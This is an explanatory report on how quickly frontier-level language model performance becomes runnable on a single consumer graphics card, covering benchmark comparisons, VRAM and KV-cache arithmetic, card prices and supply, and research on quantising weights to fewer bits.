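# How Often Frontier-Level Language Models Become Runnable on One Consumer Graphics Card Within a Year

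## What it means to run a frontier-level model on one consumer card

The strongest large language models run in data centres, and people use them over the internet. Smaller ones run on the graphics card of a gaming computer. The two can differ much less in test scores than in size. On 14 August 2026 Qwen, the research lab of the Chinese company Alibaba, released Qwen3.8 27B, which takes up about 17 GB in compressed form. Within days it scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of nine tests. In *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) compared that score with those of some much larger models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna also scored 52, while GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which are about 28 and 63 times as large as Qwen3.8 27B, scored 53.

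A frontier model is one at or near the best measured performance on its release date. Qwen3.8 27B's score of 52 was well short of that in August 2026. On 6 August, Artificial Analysis (2026), the benchmarking company behind the index, ranked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 first with 63. Qwen3.8 27B tied with Luna, a current commercial product, but OpenAI counts Luna among the smaller models of the GPT-5.6 family. Willison (2026) judged in *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things* that the model would have competed with the best and most expensive proprietary models a year earlier, which would place it at the frontier of that time.

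The number of frontier-level models that become runnable on one consumer graphics card within a year depends heavily on what "frontier-level" and "running on one card" mean.

### Models, weights and cards

A language model consists mostly of parameters, also called weights, which are numbers that the developer sets through training and the program uses to compute output from input. A model with "27B" in its name has 27 billion of them. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and generates them one at a time. Many current models generate a long series of reasoning tokens before the answer. Users can often choose the amount of reasoning, so one model can have several scores, under labels such as "low", "xhigh" or "max".

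A model is open-weight if its developer publishes the weights, which lets anyone download and run it. Otherwise the model is closed, and outsiders can only send requests to servers run by the developer or a licensed partner.

A graphics card does many multiplications at once and has its own fast memory, called VRAM. Among Nvidia's consumer cards, the RTX 4090 has 24 GB of VRAM and the RTX 5090 has 32 GB. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, gave the price of the RTX 5090 as under $2,500. "One card" can also mean a data-centre card, such as the H100. When OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025, Artificial Analysis called the larger one the most intelligent model that can run on a single H100 and the smaller one the most intelligent that can run on a consumer card (quoted in Willison, 2025).

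To run at a good speed, a model needs all its weights in VRAM. Developers commonly publish weights at 16 bits, or two bytes, each. Willison (2026), in *Qwen3.6-27B*, gave the resulting file sizes for two Qwen models: 55.6 GB for one with 27 billion parameters and 807 GB for one with 397 billion. Neither fits on a gaming card. Quantisation, which stores each weight in fewer bits, reduced the smaller file to 16.8 GB at about 4 bits per weight, which does fit. Very large models remain too big even after quantisation. At half a byte per weight, the 753 billion parameters of GLM-5.2 still take up about 377 GB, more than eleven RTX 5090s can hold.

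Most of the largest models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the weights are used for each token. This saves computation but not storage, because the next token may need other weights. Qwen3.8-Max, a larger model in the same family as Qwen3.8 27B, has 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 95 billion are active at a time, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, a 2026 article from DeepLearning.AI. Even those 95 billion would not fit on a gaming card at 4 bits each. An owner can keep some of the weights in the computer's main memory, a technique called offloading, but this slows the model down. The card also has to hold the KV cache, the model's intermediate results for the text so far, which grows as the text gets longer.

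### Three readings of the question

The strictest reading, which we can call the same-model reading, requires the frontier model itself to run on the card. Closed models rarely meet this standard because their weights can't be downloaded. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B vs GPT-5.6 Luna* lists Luna's weights as "Not available" and leaves its size blank. Luna might be small enough for a gaming card, but nobody outside OpenAI and its partners can try running it on one, and Willison presumes that it is a good deal bigger than 27B.

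The obstacle to running open-weight models on one consumer card is their size. The published weights also sometimes lack features of the product that earned the scores. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* reports that the downloadable Qwen3.8-Max handles only text and lacks the hosted version's full million-token context. Even if some future method shrank the downloadable version to fit on a card, it would not be quite the same model as the hosted one.

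Most published claims use the weaker, same-score reading, in which a different and smaller model matches the frontier model's earlier score. One way to achieve this is distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. The DeepLearning.AI article describes Qwen3.8 27B as a distilled descendant of the Max model. Epoch AI is comparing scores when it reports that the best models for a single consumer card trail the frontier by 6 to 12 months. Artificial Analysis (2026) similarly wrote in April that small Qwen models, even with reasoning switched off, matched the scores of frontier reasoning models from less than a year before.

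Scores have the great merit that anyone can check them, but "the same score" is a less definite idea than it sounds. Different tests give different winners. Qwen published its own results for the 27B model beside those of Claude Opus 4.6, a frontier model of early 2026. Nine of the text tests have a figure for both. The small model wins five and loses four:

| Test | Qwen3.8 27B | Claude Opus 4.6 (max) |
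|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (software engineering) | 61.7 | 53.4 |
| QwenSWEBench (software engineering, Qwen's own test) | 79.0 | 63.8 |
| CoWorkBench (office work, Qwen's own test) | 70.7 | 68.2 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 79.5 | 62.5 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (competitive programming) | 90.3 | 88.8 |
| Terminal Bench 2.1 (work at a command line) | 73.0 | 78.2 |
| NL2Repo-Bench (writing whole code repositories) | 42.3 | 47.6 |
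| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 89.2 | 91.3 |
| HLE (hard questions from many fields) | 30.8 | 40.0 |

The result depends on the test chosen, ranging from a match within months on SWE-bench Pro to a nine-point gap on HLE. The wins also deserve some suspicion, since two of the five are on tests that Qwen built. On SWE-bench Pro, Qwen corrected faulty tasks and reran the other models on the corrected version, but it kept the officially reported figure for Opus, so the Qwen and Opus scores are not directly comparable.

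A composite index averages out some of this. In a recent version, Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* weights knowledge work, coding, science and a general category equally. But the company changes the component tests every few months, which changes the scores. Qwen3.8 27B and Luna tied at 52 on the August 2026 version. On the later version 4.3.2, Luna has 37 and Qwen3.8 27B has 34. On version 5.0.2, the Qwen model has 20, according to Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B*. The model's weights did not change in between. Sebastian Raschka, who keeps a public gallery of model data, stores the date and index version with each score because a difference between versions may come from the tests and not from the models. Scores are comparable only within one version, and even the order of two models can change from one version to the next.

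Artificial Analysis tests models through the interfaces of companies that host them, so the 52 is not a score for the 17 GB file that runs on the card. The 52 was also measured at the "xhigh" reasoning setting. Willison advised people with ordinary hardware to start with low reasoning or none, so a home user who follows his advice is not running the configuration that scored 52. On version 4.3.2, the model drops from 34 to 26 at the low setting and to 20 with reasoning off.

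Most people probably have the same-work reading in mind, in which the small model does the job as well as the frontier model did. The evidence on this is mostly testimony. Willison ran the 17 GB file on a MacBook Pro with 128 GB of memory and on an Nvidia DGX Spark, a small desktop machine for AI work. Neither is a gaming card. He found that the model could write code, mark objects in photographs and drive a coding agent, a program that lets a model read files and run commands by itself. With its default settings, the model took 21 minutes to draw a pelican on a bicycle, using 22,276 reasoning tokens for a drawing of 3,223 tokens. With reasoning off, it took a little over two minutes and got the bicycle frame wrong. It also built a small web tool in one attempt with reasoning on, but the version it built with reasoning off was broken.

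Speed was his one serious complaint, and others share it. A developer writing at Pedal Assist Coding liked the results but found that some work took 15 to 20 times as long on a Mac Studio as with Claude Sonnet, a hosted model. Georgi Gerganov, who created llama.cpp, a widely used program for running models locally, has used a gaming card. In a comment reproduced in Willison (2026), he said he used the earlier Qwen3.6 27B almost daily for "small mundane tasks", partly on an RTX 5090.

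None of these people ran a controlled comparison with a frontier model from the year before, so their reports do not establish whether the models do the same work. The reports do give some reason to think that equal scores overstate how similar the models are. Epoch AI suspects that its own estimate has this problem, because developers of small open models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks. The lag in real use may therefore be somewhat longer than the lag in scores.

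### Lags, base rates and unfinished cases

A forecaster who wants a probability for the next frontier model can start from the share of earlier frontier models that a card-sized model matched in time. That share is the base rate. The set of earlier models that go into it is the reference class. The lag of a frontier model is the time from its release to the first model that fits on one consumer card and matches it on a stated measure. Here are five invented frontier models:

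| Model | Age when the data end | Lag | Matched within 12 months? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 months | 8 months | yes |
| B | 32 months | 15 months | no |
| C | 25 months | 11 months | yes |
| D | 18 months | 9 months | yes |
| E | 5 months | more than 5 months | unknown |

Model E is a censored case because nobody had matched it when the data ended, so its lag is known only to exceed five months. Leaving it out gives a base rate of three in four, or 75%, for a match within a year. Counting it as a failure gives three in five, or 60%, but that is premature because E could still be matched in the next seven months. After those seven months, the rate will be either 60% or 80%. If E were fourteen months old and still unmatched, its exact lag would still be unknown, but it would count as a failure and the base rate would be 60%.

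The choice of reference class can matter just as much. Suppose A and C were only near the top when they came out, and a stricter forecaster counts only models that were first. Then B and D are the only cases left with a known result, and the base rate falls to 50%. Or suppose all five models were closed and stayed closed, and the forecaster uses the same-model reading. Then there are no matches, however good the small models become. With so few cases, one decision about what to include can easily change the answer more than any refinement of the statistics.

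### Why the answer matters

A developer that hosts a model can monitor requests, refuse some of them, close abusive accounts, change the model's behaviour or withdraw it. It can do none of this to a copy on someone else's computer. Alibaba released Qwen3.8 27B under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets developers use, modify and redistribute it commercially, according to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits*.

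Publishing the weights of a very large model already gives up much of this control, but few teams can run 2.4 trillion parameters themselves, and the rest depend on a hosting company that could in principle refuse them. A model that fits on a gaming card removes that dependence too. This is a large part of its appeal to people with private data or no internet connection, and it also worries people who think about misuse. If a laboratory finds that its new hosted model is dangerously good at something and adds filters, the lag is a rough estimate of how long it will take for a comparable skill to become available without them. The estimate is rough because a composite score may be a poor measure of that particular skill, so the same-work reading is the relevant one here.

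Alibaba has since launched a successor, Qwen4 35B A3B, and Artificial Analysis now lists Qwen3.8 27B as deprecated. Anyone who downloaded the 17 GB file can keep using it.

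## How much memory a model needs and what one card holds

The 17 GB file of Qwen3.8 27B leaves a 24 GB card only a few gigabytes for everything else the program has to keep in memory. Those few gigabytes decide whether the owner gets a useful model or only one that loads. Epoch AI needed a general rule about this in order to say which models count as runnable on one card, and it used a simple sum:

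VRAM needed = weights + KV cache + runtime overhead

Epoch AI allowed 0.54 bytes per parameter for the weights, a figure it calls typical of 4-bit models. It set the KV cache at 6.6 GiB, assuming a text of about 8,000 tokens, one byte per stored number and a model shaped like Meta's Llama. It added 2 GiB for overhead such as Nvidia's software on the card and memory lost to fragmentation. A GiB, or gibibyte, is 2^30 bytes, about 7% more than a gigabyte.

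Epoch AI assumed that a 24 GB card holds 22.37 GiB and a 32 GB card holds 29.80 GiB. Subtracting 8.6 GiB for cache and overhead leaves 13.8 GiB on the smaller card, or 14.8 billion bytes, which is enough for about 27 billion parameters at 0.54 bytes each. The same calculation gives 42 billion parameters for the larger card, close to Epoch AI's ceiling of about 40 billion.

The method is sound, but several of the inputs look wrong when we compare them with current models and cards.

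### How large the cache is

Attention layers relate each new token to the earlier ones. For every token, such a layer computes a key, which is used to find that token later, and a value, which holds the information to retrieve. The program stores both so that it doesn't have to compute them again, and this store is the KV cache. Each layer has several heads that work in parallel, so the cache takes up

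2 × layers × key-value heads × head width × tokens × bytes per number

The 2 stands for one key and one value, and the head width is how many numbers each contains. The University of Virginia's *Calculating GPU Memory Requirements* uses a simpler version, with the full width of the model in place of heads times head width. That works for full multi-head attention, the original design, in which every head has its own keys and values, but not for grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set. SitePoint gives the longer form, which covers both.

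Qwen lists the numbers for Qwen3.8 27B. It has 64 layers, 24 query heads, 4 key-value heads and a head width of 256. Only 16 of the 64 layers use ordinary attention with a growing cache. We can put these numbers into the formula one change at a time, at one byte per number:

| Design | Cache per token | Cache for 8,192 tokens | Cache for 262,144 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full multi-head attention in all 64 layers (24 key-value heads) | 768 KiB | 6 GiB | 192 GiB |
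| Grouped-query attention in all 64 layers (4 key-value heads) | 128 KiB | 1 GiB | 32 GiB |
| Grouped-query attention in 16 layers (the actual model) | 32 KiB | 0.25 GiB | 8 GiB |

The last column shows the longest text the model supports without special extension. Epoch AI's estimate of 6.6 GiB is close to the 6 GiB in the first row, so it is about what the model would need with full multi-head attention. The actual model needs about a twenty-fifth as much.

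The difference grows with the length of the text. Epoch AI warned that reasoning models can average 20,000 tokens of output, which by its assumptions would raise the cache to about 15 GiB, so a 27B model would no longer fit on a 24 GB card. Qwen3.8 27B needs about 0.6 GiB for the same output. Older small models fall between the two. Raschka's *LLM Memory Calculator* puts the earlier Qwen3 8B at 144 KiB per token with two bytes per number. Qwen3.8 27B, also at two bytes per number, needs 64 KiB, less than half as much for a model more than three times the size.

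### The ceilings recomputed

Epoch AI's conversion of the card's capacity is also doubtful. Graphics memory comes in binary sizes, so a card sold as 24 GB normally has 24 GiB. In a recording published with Axel Labs' *Unmodified 748B DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on one RTX 4090* (2026), the dashboard shows 22.7 of 24.0 GiB in use, so the program was using more memory than Epoch AI calculated the card had.

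On the other hand, 0.54 bytes per parameter is too low for Q4_K_M, a popular 4-bit format. According to SitePoint, that format uses about 4.8 effective bits per weight, or 0.6 bytes. The two file sizes Willison gave for Qwen3.6 27B imply the same figure.

Making these corrections in turn gives the following ceilings:

| Assumptions | 24 GB card | 32 GB card |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's own | 27B | 42B (stated as about 40B) |
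| Card holds its full 24 or 32 GiB | 31B | 47B |
| Also 0.6 bytes per parameter | 28B | 42B |
| Also a cache of 0.25 GiB | 39B | 53B |

The first two corrections nearly cancel out. The cache matters much more, at least for short texts, and also affects which older models belong in the record. Epoch AI included models of up to 28B parameters for the period when the RTX 4090 was the best consumer card. That rule would exclude Qwen2.5 32B, released in September 2024 with about 33 billion parameters. At 0.6 bytes per parameter, its weights take 18.4 GiB. With 1 GiB of cache and 2 GiB of overhead, the total is 21.4 GiB, which fits on an RTX 4090.

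But the bottom row is too generous as a guide to real use. It assumes 8,192 tokens of text, which a coding agent can fill with a few files. It also keeps Epoch AI's figure of 2 GiB for overhead, and tests on real cards don't support that figure.

### Designs that save memory and designs that save time

Most model designs described as "efficient" do not reduce the largest part of the memory a model needs, so an "efficient" new model will not necessarily fit on a smaller card.

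The other 48 layers of Qwen3.8 27B use linear attention. Each one keeps a table of fixed size and updates it as the text goes on, instead of storing a key and a value for every token. Based on Qwen's published dimensions, these tables should contain about 38 million numbers in total, or 75 MB at two bytes each, regardless of the text's length. A table of fixed size can't preserve every detail of a long text, which is a good reason to keep some ordinary attention layers as well.

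Sliding-window attention limits a layer to the most recent tokens, so its cache stops growing once the window is full. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash combines it with several ways of compressing and sharing the rest of the cache. According to AMAImedia's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, which reproduces DeepSeek's description of the model, the main cache takes 890 bytes per token. At that rate, a million tokens take less than 1 GB.

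Yet this model has 748 billion parameters. Its main part, a mixture-of-experts design, has 552 billion, and a lookup memory has the other 196 billion. Each token uses only a few entries from the lookup memory. The model activates 8 billion parameters per token while reading the prompt and 16 billion while writing, but all 748 billion take up memory.

A mixture-of-experts model is a poor use of scarce VRAM. Epoch AI notes that such models do better than dense models (which use all their weights for every token) with the same number of active parameters, but worse than dense models with the same total. When memory is the limit, total parameters are the right comparison. Some owners will still accept worse results for the sake of speed. Going by its name, Qwen4 35B A3B has 35 billion parameters, with 3 billion active. At 0.6 bytes per parameter, it would take about 19.6 GiB, which fits on a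 24 GB card, and it reads less than a tenth of that for each token.

Multi-token prediction, or MTP, also saves time. A small extra part of the model drafts several tokens ahead, and the full model checks them together. Each correct guess saves a separate pass through the weights. The extra part also needs memory, which leaves slightly less room on a card that the model already nearly fills.

| Design | Weights to store | KV cache | Speed |
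|---|---|---|---|
| Grouped-query attention | Almost unchanged | Several times smaller | Faster on long texts |
| Sliding-window attention | Unchanged | Stops growing in the layers that use it | Faster on long texts |
| Linear attention | Little changed | Replaced by a table of fixed size | Faster on long texts |
| Mixture-of-experts | All must be stored | Unchanged | Much faster per token |
| Multi-token prediction | Slightly more | Slightly more | Faster output |

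None of the five makes the weights substantially smaller. Only fewer parameters or fewer bits per parameter can do that.

### Tests on the RTX 3090, 4090 and 5090

Tom's Hardware's *Benchmarking Qwen 3.8 27B on RTX 5090 and beyond* gives the most useful check on these sums. It tested 4-bit versions of the model with llama.cpp, vLLM and SGLang. The model's full context is 262,144 tokens. vLLM and SGLang also support output from several cards at once.

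| Hardware | Program | Context available | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 (24 GB) | llama.cpp | About 112,000 tokens | No sudden slowdown on long texts |
| RTX 4090 (24 GB) | llama.cpp | About 112,000 tokens | Severe slowdown on long texts |
| RTX 5090 (32 GB) | llama.cpp | 262,144 tokens | Wait of roughly 30 minutes for the first token on long texts |
| RTX 5090 | vLLM | About 32,000 tokens | 20 tokens per second |
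| RTX 5090 | SGLang | 37,740 tokens | Almost three times as fast as vLLM |
| Two RTX 5090s | vLLM | 262,144 tokens | 70–80 tokens per second, or 100–110 with MTP |

In these tests, the software clearly limited the results as much as the cards did. On one RTX 5090, llama.cpp fits the whole context but takes half an hour to start answering, which is too slow to be practical. vLLM and SGLang answer in reasonable time, but fit a third or less of the context that the older 24 GB cards offer. A slowdown affected the RTX 4090 but not the older RTX 3090, which has the same amount of memory, so the testers suspected a bug.

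Without MTP, a card has to read all 17 GB of weights to generate each token. The RTX 5090 can read about 1.8 TB per second, which limits it to about 105 tokens per second. vLLM reached a fifth of that, so by this rough estimate the software was losing most of the card's potential speed. The testers could not turn on MTP with vLLM on a single card because there was not enough memory left for it.

*Qwen3.8 27B NVFP4* reports much better results with another 4-bit version, claiming that one RTX 5090 can run it with vLLM at the full context length and 80.6 tokens per second. Adding a separate 1.41 GB drafting model reportedly raises the speed to 155.8 tokens per second, above the limit for generating one token at a time. Running at full length is plausible, since this version's cache uses one byte per number and so needs only 8 GiB. But the figures come from the version's maker, and the accuracy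 check behind them had only 20 questions. Tom's Hardware used a recipe from vLLM's maintainers, which is closer to what an ordinary owner would try first.

Tests on the 24 GB cards give an estimate of the overhead. The weights take 15.8 GiB and a cache of 112,000 tokens takes about 3.5 GiB at one byte per number, the precision the testers had to use, for a total of 19.3 GiB. The testers ran out of memory near 112,000 tokens, so overhead must have taken closer to 4.7 GiB than 2 GiB. With only 2 GiB of overhead, there would have been room for about 200,000 tokens. The University of Virginia's rule of thumb, which adds a fifth to the weights, gives 3.2 GiB, which is also too low.

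Adding back 3.5 GiB of cache and 4.7 GiB of overhead lowers the ceilings to about 28B on a 24 GB card and 43B on a 32 GB card. These are almost the same as Epoch AI's, although nearly every input has changed. The 28B figure is bound to fit because it comes from a 27B model that just fitted. The 43B figure is an extrapolation, and a model of that size would probably need more cache. Still, 28B and 40B seem reasonable limits for work with long texts. For short conversations, an owner can run models well above these limits.

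The tests also show that a model that fits on one card can still require extra hardware and setup. The model needed all the memory on the 24 GB cards, so the testers recommend a second graphics card for the display, unless the machine runs without a display. With vLLM, the test computer's 64 GB of main memory was not enough to load the model the first time, and the testers had to set aside another 64 GB on the disk. "Running on one card" should reasonably allow for some trouble of this kind, but most people would expect less of it from a consumer product.

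### Offloading most of the model

These ceilings all assume that the whole model sits in VRAM, but offloading lets part of it sit in main memory. In a December 2026 demonstration, Axel Labs, a company developing a private AI assistant, ran the 748-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash this way on a machine with one active RTX 4090. It did not further compress the released weights, which take up 510.3 GB. Its program kept 468.1 GiB in main memory and used 22.7 GiB on the card.

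The filmed run produced an animated drawing of a pelican on a bicycle, with reasoning off. After a wait of 4.5 seconds, the model generated 6,862 tokens at an average of 78.76 per second. On 18 shorter requests for prose and code, it averaged 42.81 tokens per second. A guess-and-check method like MTP may explain part of the difference, because the code for a drawing is repetitive and easier to guess. In another test, the model correctly found all three values it was asked for in a log of about 128,000 tokens, but the first token took 197 seconds to arrive.

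Such speeds are possible because the model is a mixture of experts that activates 16 billion of its 748 billion parameters, about 2%, for each token. A dense model of this size would have to read about 500 GB per token.

This is Axel Labs' demonstration of its own product. The company published the prompt, the output and the timings, so a reader can check the arithmetic. The published files don't include the program, which a reader would need to repeat the run.

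If the figures are right, the run meets the literal description of a frontier-level model on one consumer card, and it is one of the few cases that come anywhere near the same-model reading. It came only about three months after AMAImedia's copy of the model appeared on 9 September 2026. DeepSeek reports that, at maximum reasoning effort, the model scores 74.2 on the software-engineering test DeepSWE, against 74.0 for Claude Opus 5, but 31.2 against 51.8 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work. The model was therefore near the frontier on some tests, but not with reasoning off, as it was in the filmed run.

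The case against counting it seems stronger. The machine held about twenty times as much of the model in main memory as on the card, and it used a server processor, the AMD EPYC 9534, so calling it "one RTX 4090" leaves out the more unusual parts of the computer. If any amount of main memory is allowed, almost any open-weight model runs on one card as soon as someone writes the software, and the question becomes how often developers publish their weights.

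Epoch AI left offloading out of its estimate and expected that including it would shorten the lag only modestly. That was reasonable when offloading made output very slow, but it will need reconsidering if others can reproduce Axel Labs' speeds.

A gaming computer with 64 GB of main memory and a 24 GB card is a middle case. It could hold a mixture-of-experts model of roughly 130 billion parameters at 4 bits, assuming the operating system takes 8 GiB. Many enthusiasts own a machine like that. A forecaster might reasonably count it, but should count it separately, because it can hold a model more than four times as large as the card alone can.

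The distinction matters less for misuse risk, because an organisation that can buy a server with 512 GB of memory can run the model in private. But the base rate here is about consumer cards, so only models that fit in VRAM count towards it.

### Why cards have not gained more memory

The RTX 3090 came out in 2020 with 24 GB of memory. The RTX 4090 had the same amount in 2022, and the RTX 5090 came with 32 GB in January 2025. The largest memory on Nvidia's gaming cards has grown only once in six years, by a third. Epoch AI lists progress in graphics cards among the reasons that small models keep up with the frontier, but because memory has grown so little, most of the improvement must have come from getting more out of models of about the same size.

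The limit is mainly commercial. Nvidia sells a workstation card, the RTX PRO 5500, with the same chip configuration as the RTX 5090 and 84 GB of memory, enough for a model of about 135 billion parameters by the calculation above. According to TechRadar's *The RTX PRO 5500 runs the exact same GB202 configuration*, a US reseller listed it at $17,999, and Reuters reported that Chinese companies had ordered more than three million at about $11,400 each. The RTX 5090 launched at $1,999, so Nvidia has little commercial reason to put this chip into gaming cards, let alone give those cards more memory.

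The RTX 5090 has become very expensive. By 1 September 2026 a standard model cost $5,090, according to TechSpot's *A standard RTX 5090 now costs $5,090* (2026). In October, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly insists the RTX 5090 isn't dead despite severe shortages* reported prices of about $7,300 on Newegg and $8,500 from third-party sellers on Amazon. TechRadar's *Lenovo and HP run out of RTX 5090 gaming desktops* found one in stock at $7,679.80 in November. Several shops listed lower prices for cards that were out of stock.

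A general shortage of memory chips partly explains this. It has also affected the next card down, the RTX 5080, whose price has risen from $999 to about $2,200, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia store quietly pulls the RTX 5080 following RTX 5090 removal*. Older 24 GB cards remain popular with people who run models at home, partly because used ones are relatively affordable.

Nvidia has not announced a successor to the RTX 5090. *Nvidia's next-gen RTX 60 GPUs might not be released until 2028* (Ahmed, September 2026) reported a leaker's claim that the next generation could be two years away. The same leaker was more hopeful around the start of December, but TechRadar's *Rumor claims Nvidia RTX 6000 GPUs are underway* still gave 2028 as the likely year and warned that memory supply could change any plan. The RTX 50 Super series, a planned refresh of the current cards, is reportedly on hold.

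These are rumours, but they are consistent, so a forecaster with a deadline in 2027 should probably assume that the best consumer card will still have 32 GB. That maximum could even fall. Tom's Hardware has reported rumours that Nvidia is ending production of the RTX 5090 and making a 24 GB version of the RTX 5080 its new top gaming card. An Nvidia executive has reportedly denied that the RTX 5090 is discontinued, and anyone who already owns one would still have 32 GB.

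## Experiments on storing weights in fewer bits

If the best gaming card stays at 32 GB, a larger model can fit on it only when each weight takes fewer bits. Qwen3.8 27B already fits as a 17 GB file, but its score of 52 came from hosted copies. Someone running the file gets similar performance only if the compression does little to reduce it.

### Rounding a block of weights

A quantisation program splits the weights into small blocks, stores one scale for each block, and replaces every weight with a small whole number. Multiplying the whole number by the scale gives an approximation of the original weight. Four bits can encode 16 values. A simple scheme uses 15 of them, the whole numbers from −7 to 7, and sets the scale so that the weight furthest from zero in the block becomes 7 or −7.

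Here is a block of eight invented weights. The largest is 0.70, so the scale is 0.70 ÷ 7 = 0.10.

| Weight | Divided by the scale | Stored number | Recovered weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.10 | −0.02 |
| −0.33 | −3.3 | −3 | −0.30 | +0.03 |
| 0.07 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.10 | +0.03 |
| 0.70 | 7.0 | 7 | 0.70 | 0 |
| −0.21 | −2.1 | −2 | −0.20 | +0.01 |
| 0.48 | 4.8 | 5 | 0.50 | +0.02 |
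| −0.04 | −0.4 | 0 | 0 | +0.04 |
| −0.56 | −5.6 | −6 | −0.60 | −0.04 |

The average size of the error is about 0.024, and no error can exceed half the scale, or 0.05. The stored numbers take 32 bits and the scale takes another 16, for a total of 48 bits, or 6 per weight. The original block took 128 bits, so this "4-bit" version is only 2.7 times smaller.

Larger blocks reduce the number of bits the scale adds per weight, to only 0.25 in a block of 64. But a larger block is more likely to contain an unusually large weight, which reduces the precision of the rest. If the 0.70 in the example were 2.80, the scale would be 0.40, and the other seven weights would all be rounded to −0.4, 0 or 0.4.

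### Roundings that protect the output

A layer multiplies its inputs by its weights and adds up the results, so an error in a weight matters only through its effect on that sum. Suppose all eight inputs in the example are 1. The exact sum is 0.23, and the rounded weights give 0.30. Rounding 0.07 down to 0 instead of up to 0.10 would increase that weight's error but bring the sum to 0.20, which is closer to 0.23.

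GPTQ, which Frantar and colleagues published in 2022, makes use of this. It runs sample text through the model to find the inputs each layer receives. It then rounds the weights in order, and after each rounding it adjusts the remaining weights to cancel as much of the output error as possible.

AWQ, which Lin and colleagues published in 2023, reduces rounding errors in the weights that multiply much larger inputs than the rest, because those errors affect the output more. Before rounding, it multiplies those weights by a factor and divides the matching inputs by the same factor, which leaves the output before rounding unchanged. Doubling the weight of 0.07 in the example would halve its largest possible error, from 0.05 to 0.025, as long as the block's scale stayed the same.

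Some llama.cpp files use a related method, which AtomicChat's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF* describes. A tool records the average squared size of each input, and the quantiser then penalises errors more heavily where the inputs are large. In Meta's model Muse Glimmer, the ten strongest of the 6,656 inputs to the attention layers accounted for 38.8% of the total on average, compared with the 0.15% expected if all inputs were equally strong. Protecting a few inputs can therefore prevent much of the damage.

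All these methods work on a finished model. Quantisation-aware training instead applies the rounding while the model is learning, so that it arrives at weights that still work after rounding. This doesn't make training cheaper, because the multiplications still run at high precision. According to Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, developers usually try rounding the finished model first and turn to quantisation-aware training if the result is too poor. Kumar and colleagues found that training with low-precision weights has much the same effect as giving the model fewer parameters:

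effective parameters = N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))

N is the actual number of parameters, P is the number of bits per weight, and γ is a constant fitted to the experimental results. The loss from removing a bit is small at first and grows quickly as P approaches zero.

### How 4 bits became the standard

The early case for storing weights in 4 bits rests on comparing the accuracy of models that take up the same amount of memory, such as a 60B model at 4 bits and a 30B model at 8 bits. *The case for 4-bit precision* (Dettmers and Zettlemoyer, 2022) made this comparison using more than 35,000 experiments on models of 19 million to 176 billion parameters, at 3 to 8 bits and with a 16-bit baseline.

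Down to 4 bits, the benefit of extra parameters outweighed the loss of precision. At 3 bits, the loss of precision mattered more, and the largest models in the OPT and Pythia families scored close to chance. The only exception was BLOOM 176B, which did slightly but not significantly better at 3 bits than at 4. Reducing the block size from 1,024 weights to 64 added 0.24 bits per weight and improved 4-bit Pythia models almost as much as a whole extra bit.

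These results are now mainly of historical interest. Dettmers and Zettlemoyer measured accuracy on four short tests, such as choosing a sensible ending for a paragraph. Current models write thousands of tokens before they answer, and developers train them on far more text per parameter than the ones tested.

Kumar and colleagues studied the effect of that extra training. They trained 465 small models, mostly of 30 to 220 million parameters, on up to 26 billion tokens, and then rounded the weights. They measured the loss, which is a penalty for predicting the next token badly. Rounding increased it by roughly

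added loss = C × (D^a / N^b) × e^(−P/c)

D is the number of training tokens, and C and the other lowercase letters are fitted constants. Since a and b are similar, the damage depends mainly on the number of training tokens per parameter. Each bit removed multiplies the damage by the same factor. More training improves the original model but makes rounding more harmful, so beyond some point it makes the quantised model worse. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a heavily trained model stores more information in its weights, so rounding errors do more harm.

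A second study, *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024), found a similar pattern in Pythia models at successive stages of training. The damage grew with the number of training tokens to the power of 0.53, so ten times as much training would make it about 3.4 times as large. Quantisation-aware training doesn't seem to prevent this. *Scaling Law for Quantization-Aware Training* (2025) found that the error also grew with training tokens in experiments that used 4 bits for both the weights and the intermediate results.

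This could be a problem for models that run on gaming cards, because developers train small models for especially long. Llama 3 8B was trained on about 2,000 tokens per parameter, a hundred times the ratio that makes the best use of a fixed amount of training compute. But the largest model Kumar and colleagues used to check their formula had 1.7 billion parameters, so applying it to a 27B model from 2026 is a long extrapolation, and direct tests are better evidence.

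### Tests of Qwen3.8 27B

The most relevant direct test is Migdał's *Benchmarking Qwen3.8 27B quantizations* (August 2026), which compared versions of the model stored at different precisions on science questions (GPQA Diamond), instruction following (IFBench) and 89 command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.1). Migdał spent about $3,000 on rented hardware. The file labels overstate the compression, so the table also gives the bits per weight implied by the file sizes.

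| Version | File size | Bits per weight | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 55 GB | 16 | Reproduced Qwen's published scores |
| "8-bit" | 29 GB | 8.4 | No clear loss; not run on Terminal-Bench |
| "4-bit" | 17 GB | 4.9 | No clear loss on any of the three |
| "2-bit" | 10.7 GB | 3.1 | Slightly lower on GPQA, unchanged on IFBench, clearly lower on Terminal-Bench |
| "1-bit" | 6.2 GB | 1.8 | Below random guessing on GPQA |

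The 4-bit result largely resolves the concern about the 17 GB file, but it doesn't prove that the file is as good as the full model, since a test of 89 tasks can easily miss a real loss of a few points. Migdał also kept the KV cache at 16 bits and reserved room for 98,000 tokens on Terminal-Bench, while a 24 GB card has room for only about 64,000 at that precision. His results don't cover a compressed cache, which the testers at Tom's Hardware used to fit longer texts.

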